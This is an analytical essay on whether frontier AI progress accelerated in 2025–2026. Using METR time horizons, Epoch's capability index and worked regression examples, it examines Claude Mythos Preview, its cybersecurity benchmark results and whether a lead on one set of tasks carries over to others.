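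### Predicting Claude Opus 4.6

METR's January table has four models from 2025 that held the record among the models re-estimated on the new tasks. They are enough for a small worked example of how surprising Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was.

| Model | Release date | Days since the first model | Horizon in minutes | $\log_2$ of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 0 | 60 | 5.91 |
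| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 51 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 164 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 273 | 320 | 8.32 |

Call the days $x$ and the logarithms $y$. Their averages are $\bar{x} = 122$ and $\bar{y} = 7.22$. The least-squares line, which makes the squared vertical distances to the four points as small as possible, has the slope

$$b = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2} = \frac{369.9}{44{,}490} = 0.00831 \text{ doublings per day}$$

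This is one doubling every 120 days. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, which is day 346. The line predicts

$$\hat{y} = 7.22 + 0.00831 \times (346 - 122) = 9.08$$

and $2^{9.08}$ is about 543 minutes, or 9 hours. The residual is the distance between the measured value and this prediction. On the logarithmic scale it is 0.41 doublings, so Opus 4.6 did 1.3 times as well as predicted. At the pace of the line, it reached 12 hours about seven weeks early.

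Whether seven weeks is a lot depends on how far models usually fall from the line. A prediction interval is the range in which one new result should fall if the old trend still holds. Its formula is

$$\hat{y} \pm t \, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}}$$

Here $s$ is the typical scatter of the $n$ earlier models around the line, which is 0.336 doublings, and $x_0$ is the date of the new model. Under the root, the 1 stands for the new model's own scatter, $1/n$ for the uncertainty in the height of the line and the last term for the uncertainty in its slope. That last term grows as the prediction moves away from the data. The multiplier $t$ allows for having estimated $s$ from very few models. Two of the four data points are used up in fitting the line, which leaves $t$ at 4.30 for a 95% interval. With hundreds of models it would be 1.96. The result is

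$$4.30 \times 0.336 \times \sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 1.13} = 2.23 \text{ doublings}$$

on either side, or a factor of 4.7. The 95% prediction interval therefore runs from about 2 to 42 hours.

Opus 4.6's result is well within the range consistent with the trend, but nearly any other result would be too. Even a model no better than o3, which was ten months older, would have fit. A model would have needed a time horizon above 42 hours to be clearly above the trend, and METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so no reliable measurement with these four models and tasks could have shown that progress was speeding up.

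Much of the interval's width came from having only four models. GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, had a horizon of roughly six hours, about half that of Opus 4.6. Adding it to the four changes the prediction for Opus 4.6 only from 9 to 8.6 hours, but narrows the interval to between 4 and 19 hours.

The comparison is also flawed because the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 dates from after METR's correction of 3 March 2026, while the January figures for the other models date from before it. METR's first published value for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, is fairer to compare with the January figures. It is 1.6 times the prediction and also falls inside both intervals.

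Epoch's trend uses 13 recent record-setting models, so its intervals are much narrower than those in the four-model example. For early February 2026, the trend line is at 157.1 points and the top of the 90% interval is at 161.3. A new model would have had to be about three and a half months ahead of the trend to score above that interval, compared with six months in the four-model example at the same 90% level. Epoch calculated its intervals by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. The four-model example skips the refitting and treats each horizon as exact.

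Even a good interval produces false alarms if people check every new record against it. If the trend hasn't changed, one new record in twenty should land above a 90% interval by chance. Epoch's index had nine new records from June 2025 to June 2026. If their errors were independent and the trend hadn't changed, there was a 37% chance that at least one would land above the interval.

The test also detects leaps much better than slowdowns. Claude Fable 5 set Epoch's record at 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in the data had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line had reached 164.5. Because the line is fitted only to record-setting models, a stall does not change the fit until a model sets the next record. One remedy Epoch has tried is to count the current record again on every day it stands.

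### Leaving one model out

Another way to judge a model's importance is to fit the line with and without it. Adding Opus 4.6 to the original four models shortens the doubling time from 120 to 109 days. On its own, this looks like a modest acceleration caused by one release. But we can leave out each of the other four models in the same way:

| Model left out | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 109 days |
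| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 days |
| o3 | 102 days |
| GPT-5 | 109 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 102 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 120 days |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the oldest model, has slightly more influence on the trend than Opus 4.6. If Sonnet's horizon had been 90 minutes instead of 60, the line would be flatter and progress would seem slower, even with the same results for the newest models. The oldest and newest models always have the most influence on the line's slope, so a new release will often change the estimated pace even when its score is ordinary.

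This test can also miss a real departure. A model in the middle of the period can be far above the line and hardly change the slope, because it mostly raises the whole line. Leaving out one model also won't help if several models share an error, for example because they all trained on similar tasks.

### Forecasting models that came later

A fairer test is to fit the line only to the earlier models and see how well it predicts the later ones. Malo and colleagues predicted eight models, rather than the one in our worked example. They fitted a line to METR's horizons for leading models released before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, and compared it with the leading models that followed. All eight were above the line, and the median model had 3.6 times the predicted horizon.

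At the seven-month doubling time of METR's longest trend, a factor of 3.6 is about a year of progress. This is strong evidence that the old line was too low, though weaker than it looks, because the eight results are not independent. A line that is slightly too flat will be too low for every later model, by a gap that grows with time, so the results can't be treated like eight separate coin flips, where the chance of all heads is 1 in 256.

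The result also depends on when the hidden period begins. Ho and colleagues made a forecast on their own index using models up to the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the following year. They deliberately chose a date that was close to the worst possible one for the forecast, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

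Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests predictions from many cutoff dates instead of one. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used each to predict the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch had decided beforehand to judge them mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. It also checked whether dropping any one observation would change which curve predicted best.

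Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. A single straight line did best on the fourth, an index based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it may have had too little data to see a change. Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well as the two lines on each of the first three measures. The evidence for acceleration is therefore good, but the data don't show what shape it has, and the possible shapes lead to very different forecasts for the next few years.

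Epoch also varied the choice of models. In one version, it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In another, it drew a straight line between each record and the next and took a value for every day, so that a company could not seem to speed up just by releasing models more often. The broad conclusions stayed the same, so the acceleration is unlikely to come only from how Epoch picked its models.

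### Has the slope changed?

One good model can produce a high score, but a claim that progress has accelerated is about the rate of improvement. The usual measure is the slope ratio, the rate after some date divided by the rate before it. METR, for example, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The simplest version compares the trend before and after a chosen date. If we choose the release of Opus 4.5, the doubling time falls from 120 days to 62, so the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.9. But the later slope comes from only two models, and with METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0 to about 6. The choice of date is also a problem, because we would probably not have picked Opus 4.5 if the next model had been disappointing.

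The alternative is to have the computer search for the date. Epoch AI did this for the ECI with data from December 2021 to December 2025. Its model is equivalent to

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

where $y$ is the record score and $t$ is time. The slope is $b$ before the break date $\tau$ and $b + c$ after it, and the two lines meet at $\tau$. Epoch tried 5,000 dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The record had risen by 8.3 points a year before that date and rose by 15.5 afterwards, a ratio of 1.85.

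The acceleration is more certain than its size or date. Epoch repeated the analysis on resampled data and got a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio. The interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so Epoch could not date the change to within a year.

A line with a bend will always fit at least as well as one without, because it has more freedom. Epoch therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, scores that penalise each extra parameter. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the record-setting models, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. This comparison still slightly favours the bent line, because trying 5,000 dates for the bend gives more chances to fit accidental patterns than an ordinary extra parameter would, and there were only 17 record-setting models to fit.

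Ho and colleagues measured how often a search like this goes wrong. When they tested their method on artificial data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in data where the speed never changed. That rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

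Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method always detects a real change. In 100 such situations, it would give 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would raise the probability of a real acceleration from 20% to only 40%. With these error rates, the method is useful for little more than flagging cases for further investigation, which is how Ho and colleagues recommend using it.

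The artificial data included runs in which all models sped up and runs in which only a quarter did. Because the method relies mainly on the leading models, it still detected the change when only a quarter sped up, though it took longer. The measured trend can therefore accelerate while most models keep improving at their old pace.

On real data, Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below their alarm threshold of 2. This finding hardly counts as independent support for Epoch's result, because both used Epoch's collection of benchmark scores. METR's horizons are better evidence because they come from different tests. Epoch found a 40% speed-up in them, starting in October 2024.

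### One break or two kinds of model?

Epoch AI has since offered a second reading of its index, based on data up to September 2026. In this reading, reasoning models started a separate trend when they arrived in September 2024, rather than a single trend changing pace in April 2024. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best other models improved by 6 points a year until early 2025.

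The new line also started higher. In September 2024 it was almost 5 points above the old one, which at the old pace was worth about nine months of progress. Two models from the following months show how much the choice of line matters:

| Model | Score | Line for other models (90% interval) | Line for reasoning models (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 (129.0 to 139.2) | 141.0 (137.6 to 144.2) |
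| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 (130.3 to 140.4) | 143.8 (140.8 to 147.0) |

OpenAI's o1 was far above anything the older models would have led us to expect, but it was a normal reasoning model. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, was slightly better than expected for its kind and would have been a very poor reasoning model. (Epoch included both models when it fitted the lines, so these are not true forecasts.)

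On the two-line reading, a new model should be compared only with earlier models of its own kind. A reasoning model released in 2026 would be compared with the record-setting reasoning models released since September 2024, but not with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though they came out only a few months earlier. On the single-break reading, those two models belong in the comparison because they came out after April 2024, in the faster period.

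If reasoning models brought a one-off jump, a line fitted across the jump will be steeper than progress was on either side, and the doubling time will come out too short. METR's 89-day doubling time since 2024 has this problem because the early models in that window were not reasoning models. All four models in the worked example were reasoning models, and their doubling time was 120 days. Four models are too few to settle the matter, but a jump would produce a difference in this direction.

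Epoch's scores also contain some evidence against the two-line reading, which implies that the older kind of model improved steadily. The record for these models rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in less than 11 months to GPT-4.5. Their progress seems to have sped up in the spring of 2024 too, before there were any reasoning models, as the single-break reading predicts. However, the early scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's interval is more than 9 points wide, and most of the apparent speed-up disappears if its true score was near the lower end. GPT-4 was also well ahead of other models when it came out, and a line that starts with an exceptional model will look flat at first.

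More data will not easily resolve this. For simplicity, Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its trend line for non-reasoning models ended in February 2025. Epoch also considers the division untidy, because developers changed several things within a few months. They used reinforcement learning more, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and they let models do more computation before answering.

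On both readings, the record should now rise by 14 or 15 points a year, so a new model that departs from one trend will usually depart from the other. Comparing a new model with the pace before 2024 is a serious mistake. If we extend the line for the older kind of model to June 2026, it reaches about 144 points, and Claude Fable 5 beats it by almost 19. Fable 5 was half a point above the prediction from the line for reasoning models.

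The readings differ more on what to expect next. If progress has one pace that sometimes changes, a single very high score is probably an outlier, and the next few records should fall back towards the trend line. If new kinds of model start new trend lines, that score could be the first point on one, as o1-mini's was in September 2024. The test is whether other models built the same way also score above the old interval. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did, and so did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the change was not confined to one company.

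The comparison also depends on the developer. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models on Epoch's reasoning line, Google DeepMind made two, and Anthropic made one, Claude Fable 5, so the frontier trend is mostly one company's record. Fable 5 was an ordinary new record against that line, but it scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only 12 days earlier. At its usual pace, the frontier takes about four months to improve that much.

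## Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump for the field or for one company?

Like Fable 5 two months later, Claude Mythos Preview looked far better than Anthropic's previous model but ordinary against the frontier. People argued about it far more than about Fable 5. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but considered its hacking skills too dangerous for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected companies so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

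### Five months above the line

The claim of a jump comes from the model's system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic used it to introduce the AECI, its own version of Epoch's ECI. Anthropic fits this index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's. The AECI scores of Anthropic's record-setting models had followed a nearly straight line over time, and Mythos Preview scored above that line.

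Anthropic gave the distance nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 above it. Dividing by the pace turns the distance into time:

$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \times 12 \approx 5.1 \text{ months}$$

Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend line, which is within the error bars. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so if Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Anthropic made about seven months of ordinary progress in those two months.

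Some people claimed more than eight months of progress in two, based on a slope ratio in the first system card. That ratio depends on when the pace is assumed to have changed. If it changed at Opus 4.5, it rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it changed at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3, which makes two months of progress equal to more than eight at the old pace. Both ratios describe much the same gain, but Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 only 61 days before, so choosing the later model roughly halves the time for the gain and doubles the apparent pace.

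The score is also uncertain, partly because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview to measure its level precisely. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic used benchmarks it already tracked, which probably favours the skills it works on most. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models have an uneven profile of this kind on public tests, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

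### The case for an acceleration

The strongest argument that progress had sped up is how steady the trend was before. Eight models in a row had stayed close to it, and then Mythos Preview came in several months of progress ahead. If the cause was a better way of training models, or AI doing more of the research, the next models should benefit too. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

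Anthropic nevertheless argues that AI assistance did not cause the bend. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains came from human research, with little help from the weaker models of the time. It shared the details with outside reviewers but not with the public, so readers have to take this largely on trust. A second argument, which is easier to check, is that Mythos Preview could not have helped much to build itself. Any AI help must therefore have come from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in later ones.

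Anthropic also estimates that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas at scale. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, puts the true gain at about 1.6 times. Todd calculates that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Opus 4.6, the model that could have contributed to Mythos Preview, helped even less.

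These estimates make it unlikely that AI-run research caused the jump. They don't rule out an acceleration with other causes, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

### Catching up with OpenAI

Ramez Naam proposed that Anthropic had simply caught up. To compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models, he converted its AECI score to Epoch's scale. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Naam found Claude models had gone from well below OpenAI's to slightly ahead, while the field as a whole had not accelerated. Greenblatt disputed that the comparison was meaningful.

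The conversion warrants caution because it only restates Anthropic's numbers on another scale. If the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's index, as Todd suspects, the converted score still reflects that mix. Todd also heard that Anthropic's scores were too high because it had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Correcting such an error would bring Mythos Preview closer to the field's trend.

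A second method avoids most of these problems. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, ran Anthropic's published benchmark scores through Epoch's own code. This put Mythos Preview at 160.4 on Epoch's scale, or 161.5 when several benchmarks that Epoch leaves out were added. Converting the AECI score directly gave 161. The agreement suggests that Naam's account is about right, although Epoch's table from September 2026 has no official score for the model.

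Epoch AI's scores for other models show how far behind Anthropic had been:

| Anthropic model | Release or announcement | Score | Best score from another developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 147.1 (o3) | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | −1.2 |
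| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 160.4 to 161.5 (estimates) | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | +1.8 to +2.9 |

Opus 4.6 had already narrowed Anthropic's gap to OpenAI. Mythos Preview scored roughly six points higher than Opus 4.6. More than one of those points only closed the rest of the gap, and about two more are what the field would have gained in two months at its usual pace.

Zvi accepts the comparison but thinks Claude models should be compared with other Claude models. Mythos Preview probably has the same weaknesses that lowered earlier Claude models' scores on the index, so if it no longer scores below its rivals, something has changed. This is a good argument about what to expect from Anthropic's next model. The jump for the field is smaller, however, because a company that moves from second place to first raises the top score by much less than it raises its own.

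### A much larger model

Todd thinks catching up is a plausible explanation, and so is a one-off boost from unusually large training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as Opus models, which suggests to him that it was about five times as large. A company that makes such a leap gets some of its future progress early. It cannot make its models five times larger every two months, so its progress should then return to roughly its earlier pace.

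A one-time jump would raise the line on a chart without changing its slope. With only one model after the break, a two-piece fit cannot distinguish such a jump from a faster pace, because a step up and a steeper line can both pass through a single point.

The first useful evidence came from Opus 4.7, a model in Anthropic's smaller, cheaper Opus series, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. It fell almost exactly on the old trend line, and Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that size explained Mythos Preview's lead. If Anthropic had found a better way to train models of every size, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the line too, unless the company had mostly finished it before the discovery. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one model, which Anthropic may have trained partly on Mythos Preview's output.

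Anthropic's statement that human research produced the gains can be true even if they came from the model's size. Zvi thinks the company had worked out how to train a model this large usefully, which would itself be a research advance. Anthropic could also have caught up by training a larger model, so the size and catch-up explanations could both be true.

### A forecast of 16 hours

METR had not yet published a time horizon for Mythos Preview, so people tried to predict it from other results. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, combined developers' reported benchmark scores into one index and compared it with METR's horizons for 14 reasoning models. The fitted equation has the form

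$$\ln H = a + b\,C$$

where $H$ is the time horizon and $C$ is the model's score on the index. Mythos Preview scored 186.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 177.0, and the equation turned the new score into a horizon of about 16 hours. Donahue tested it by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its horizon from the others. The typical error was 9%.

That error makes the forecast look more certain than it was, because Mythos Preview scored almost ten points higher than any model in the data. Of six kinds of curve fitted to a slightly larger set of models, four gave 10 to 17 hours, one gave 27 and one gave less than 8. Predictions from single benchmarks ranged from 5 to 18 hours. The equation also gave about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with METR's 12.

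A horizon of 16 hours would have been unremarkable, because Opus 4.6 was already at 12. At one doubling every 120 days, the pace in the worked example above, the record would reach 17 hours in two months. Todd expected about 40 hours because METR's results had followed the AECI closely in the past. In May, METR estimated "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55, which was compatible with both forecasts.

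The stricter 80% horizon was more useful. Donahue's equation predicted 2.7 hours, and Todd expected about 6, which he equated with six months of progress in two months. The measured horizon was about four hours, up from 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. At the pace Todd's comparison implies, that is about four and a half months of progress in two months. Mythos Preview therefore seems to have been ahead of the trend on METR's tasks, though by less than on Anthropic's own index.

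### Breaking into networks

The evidence for a jump is strongest in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index and compares new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

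A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different result, putting Mythos Preview less than one month ahead and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Much of the disagreement probably arises because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some early tests used an internal version about as good as GPT-5.5, while the companies in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one. Several of the early benchmarks were also nearly at their limit. The earlier analysis relied heavily on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, but Epoch considers that benchmark essentially saturated. Newer, harder tests clearly separated the two models, so Epoch's estimate is better.

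The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, ran Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent has to complete 32 steps on its own to take over the network, which Anthropic says would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version finished six. GPT-5.5 finished two attempts in the first reports and three in later ones.

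Counting only complete attacks makes steady progress look sudden. Opus 4.6 never finished, but its best attempt reached step 28 of 32. If an agent has the same 90% chance of getting through each step, it completes all 32 in 3% of attempts. At 96% per step it completes them in 27% of attempts, and at 98% in 52%. A gain of a few percentage points per step is therefore enough to turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does. The change still matters to an attacker, since breaking into most of a network may be worth little.

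On a harder range, called Cooling Tower, the stronger version of Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts and every other model finished none. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if two equally good models finish three attempts between them, one model will have finished all three about a fifth of the time. But the result agrees with Epoch's index, which did not include this result.

Epoch's index mostly measures the ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. The evidence on finding new ones is much less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

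### The check from a second developer

Another company's result is the best test of these explanations because most causes specific to Anthropic wouldn't affect it. OpenAI has its own training data, staff and internal tests. Its next model should have been close to the old trend if Mythos Preview was ahead because of Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, a private discovery or one very large training run, and far above the trend if progress had sped up across the industry. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced, too soon for OpenAI to have copied it.

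To apply this test to general capability, we need a line that the new models did not influence. Epoch's published trend includes GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that does more computation per answer, as well as Claude Fable 5. A least-squares line through only the 11 record-setting reasoning models from before April 2026 rises by 13.4 points a year. It gives these predictions:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Prediction | Difference |
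|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 160.4 to 161.5 (estimates) | 158.8 | +1.6 to +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.4 | +2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 161.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 162.8 | −1.2 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was about two months ahead of the line, much like Mythos Preview. That put it at the edge of the 90% prediction interval, which extends about 2.3 points either side of the line. The field may therefore have been moving somewhat faster than before in the spring of 2026, but not by enough to put it five to eight months ahead, as people had inferred from Anthropic's own line. Most of the jump on Anthropic's line was specific to the company.

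In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, but by less than half as much as Mythos Preview. This is consistent with the whole field speeding up and Anthropic also having a lead in exploiting security weaknesses. But GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token, so a user with a fixed budget might have seen a smaller gap or none.

A second developer's result can still mislead if both companies train for the same popular benchmarks. Their scores would then rise together without their models improving as much at other work.

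### The models that followed

Mythos Preview remained Anthropic's strongest model for two months. Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, did not surpass it. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos Preview's successor as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners.

Fable 5 tested whether the faster pace in Anthropic's slope ratios had continued. If it had, nine more weeks would have added 5 points at the lower ratio and almost 12 at the higher one. On Epoch's scale, Fable 5 scored only 1 to 2 points above the estimates for Mythos Preview, while the old pace would have added about 2. Anthropic's scale is not identical to Epoch's, but the difference is unlikely to hide a gain of 5 points or more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released six weeks later, reports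 that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Opus 5 was also below the field's trend line. Nobody else had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, so the lead over the trend that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro had opened in April was gone.

The record score has since risen a great deal. Epoch collected its data on 1 September, two days before the first results for GPT-6 Astra. A newer copy of the index, on Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.7*, lists a best score of 173. Older models score about a point higher in that copy than in the September data, so the comparable figure is about 172. Epoch's September trend line does not reach 172 until late February 2027, although its 90% interval includes that score from October 2026. Models like Mythos Preview may have helped to build the latest ones, which is the delayed effect that Anthropic said it could not yet observe. The rise could equally be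 a one-off jump by another company.

The releases up to August are fairly strong evidence against a lasting acceleration that began with Mythos Preview. They fit better with a step up by one company, Anthropic, which caught up with OpenAI and briefly passed it, probably with the help of a much larger model. It is hard to tell how much of the step came from size, because Anthropic has not published the model's training compute. The later record weakens the case against acceleration in general, but an acceleration that appears only after a flat summer does little to support the claim people made in April.

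## Does a lead on one set of tasks carry over to others?

Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity but only about two months ahead on a broad index. If a single ability produced all of a model's scores, the two leads should have been about equal, and the best model on METR's tasks would also be the best at mathematics or at reading charts. If developers specialise, a record on one set of tasks is weak evidence about performance on others. The evidence partly supports both explanations, and how much it supports each depends on which models are compared.

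### How well one number fits

The ECI assumes a single ability. To see how well this assumption holds, Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual benchmark scores with the scores its overall capability would predict. On average, the predictions explained 71% of the variation in scores ($R^2$ = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% ($R^2$ = 0.81) on those with more than 40.

They also tried to predict METR's time horizons from capability. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest, where $R^2$ was 0.85:

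$$H = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Here $H$ is the 50% time horizon in minutes and $C$ is the model's capability on their scale. Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was a worse predictor than guessing the average horizon, even though most of METR's tasks involve software.

The formula can be compared with horizons that METR measured in 2025:

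| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | about 80 minutes |

The predictions for the OpenAI and xAI models are within a third of METR's values, which is good given how wide METR's intervals are. Claude Opus 4 did almost twice as well as predicted. It was more than five months behind o3 on the index but nearly level with it on METR's tasks.

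Other researchers have looked for the common ability with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variance between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that this sum accounts for about half the variance in the ECI's data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounts for 90%, compared with the usual 40 to 60% in human intelligence tests. But he used only five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, while Epoch's data also include computer use and questions about videos.

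Both shares are inflated, because the models come from different years. As Krakauer notes, early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which makes any two tests look closely related. Suppose the average model improves by 14 points a year on two tests, and each model also has its own strengths on each test, unrelated to each other, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Among models released evenly over three years, the correlation between the tests is

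$$\frac{147}{147 + 9} = 0.94$$

where 147 is the variance that comes from release dates ($42^2/12$) and 9 is the variance from individual strengths. Among models released within the same six months, the first number falls to about 4 and the correlation to 0.31. If we pick two models from the three-year group, the one that does better on the first test also does better on the second about 89% of the time. In the six-month group, that happens only about 60% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip.

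A common factor can therefore predict very well that GPT-5 will beat GPT-4 on a new test, but still be poor at predicting which of the current leading models will win. METR (2026) similarly said of its own chart in January that there is little sense in caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 10 or 20% above the previous best.

The common factor may also have weakened. Krakauer repeated his analysis on four tests for separate periods. The first component's share of the variance was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. This would fit with developers starting to specialise, but the last period has only four models. Unrelated scores for four models on four tests would give a first component of around 60% on average, so the fall could be due to the small sample.

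### The Claude pattern

After removing the general component from its data, Epoch AI found a second component, which it named "Claudiness". This component is much weaker and at the edge of statistical significance. Models score high on it if they are good at office tasks, computer use and a factory-building game, but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

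Epoch considers two explanations for the large general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to train each ability. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. But in the deep world, a lead on METR's tasks should carry over to work that nobody has tested, whereas in the contingent world it should carry over only to skills the developer also trained.

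The Claude pattern is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

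The pattern has since weakened in mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that recent Claude models still did better on software than their overall scores would suggest. But in mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall scores, while earlier models had larger gaps. Both explanations allow for this, because Anthropic may have improved a general ability or trained harder on mathematics.

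Specialisation is a particular problem for METR's chart because a few long tasks can decide which model holds the record. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the topic of every task is public, and that a developer that already concentrates on software could benefit from training on those topics without meaning to.

### Similar growth at very different levels

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons outside software, using nine existing benchmarks and models available by mid-2025. For many of the benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score. It therefore assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's own tasks, with $\beta$ at about 0.6, and estimated the horizon that would produce that score.

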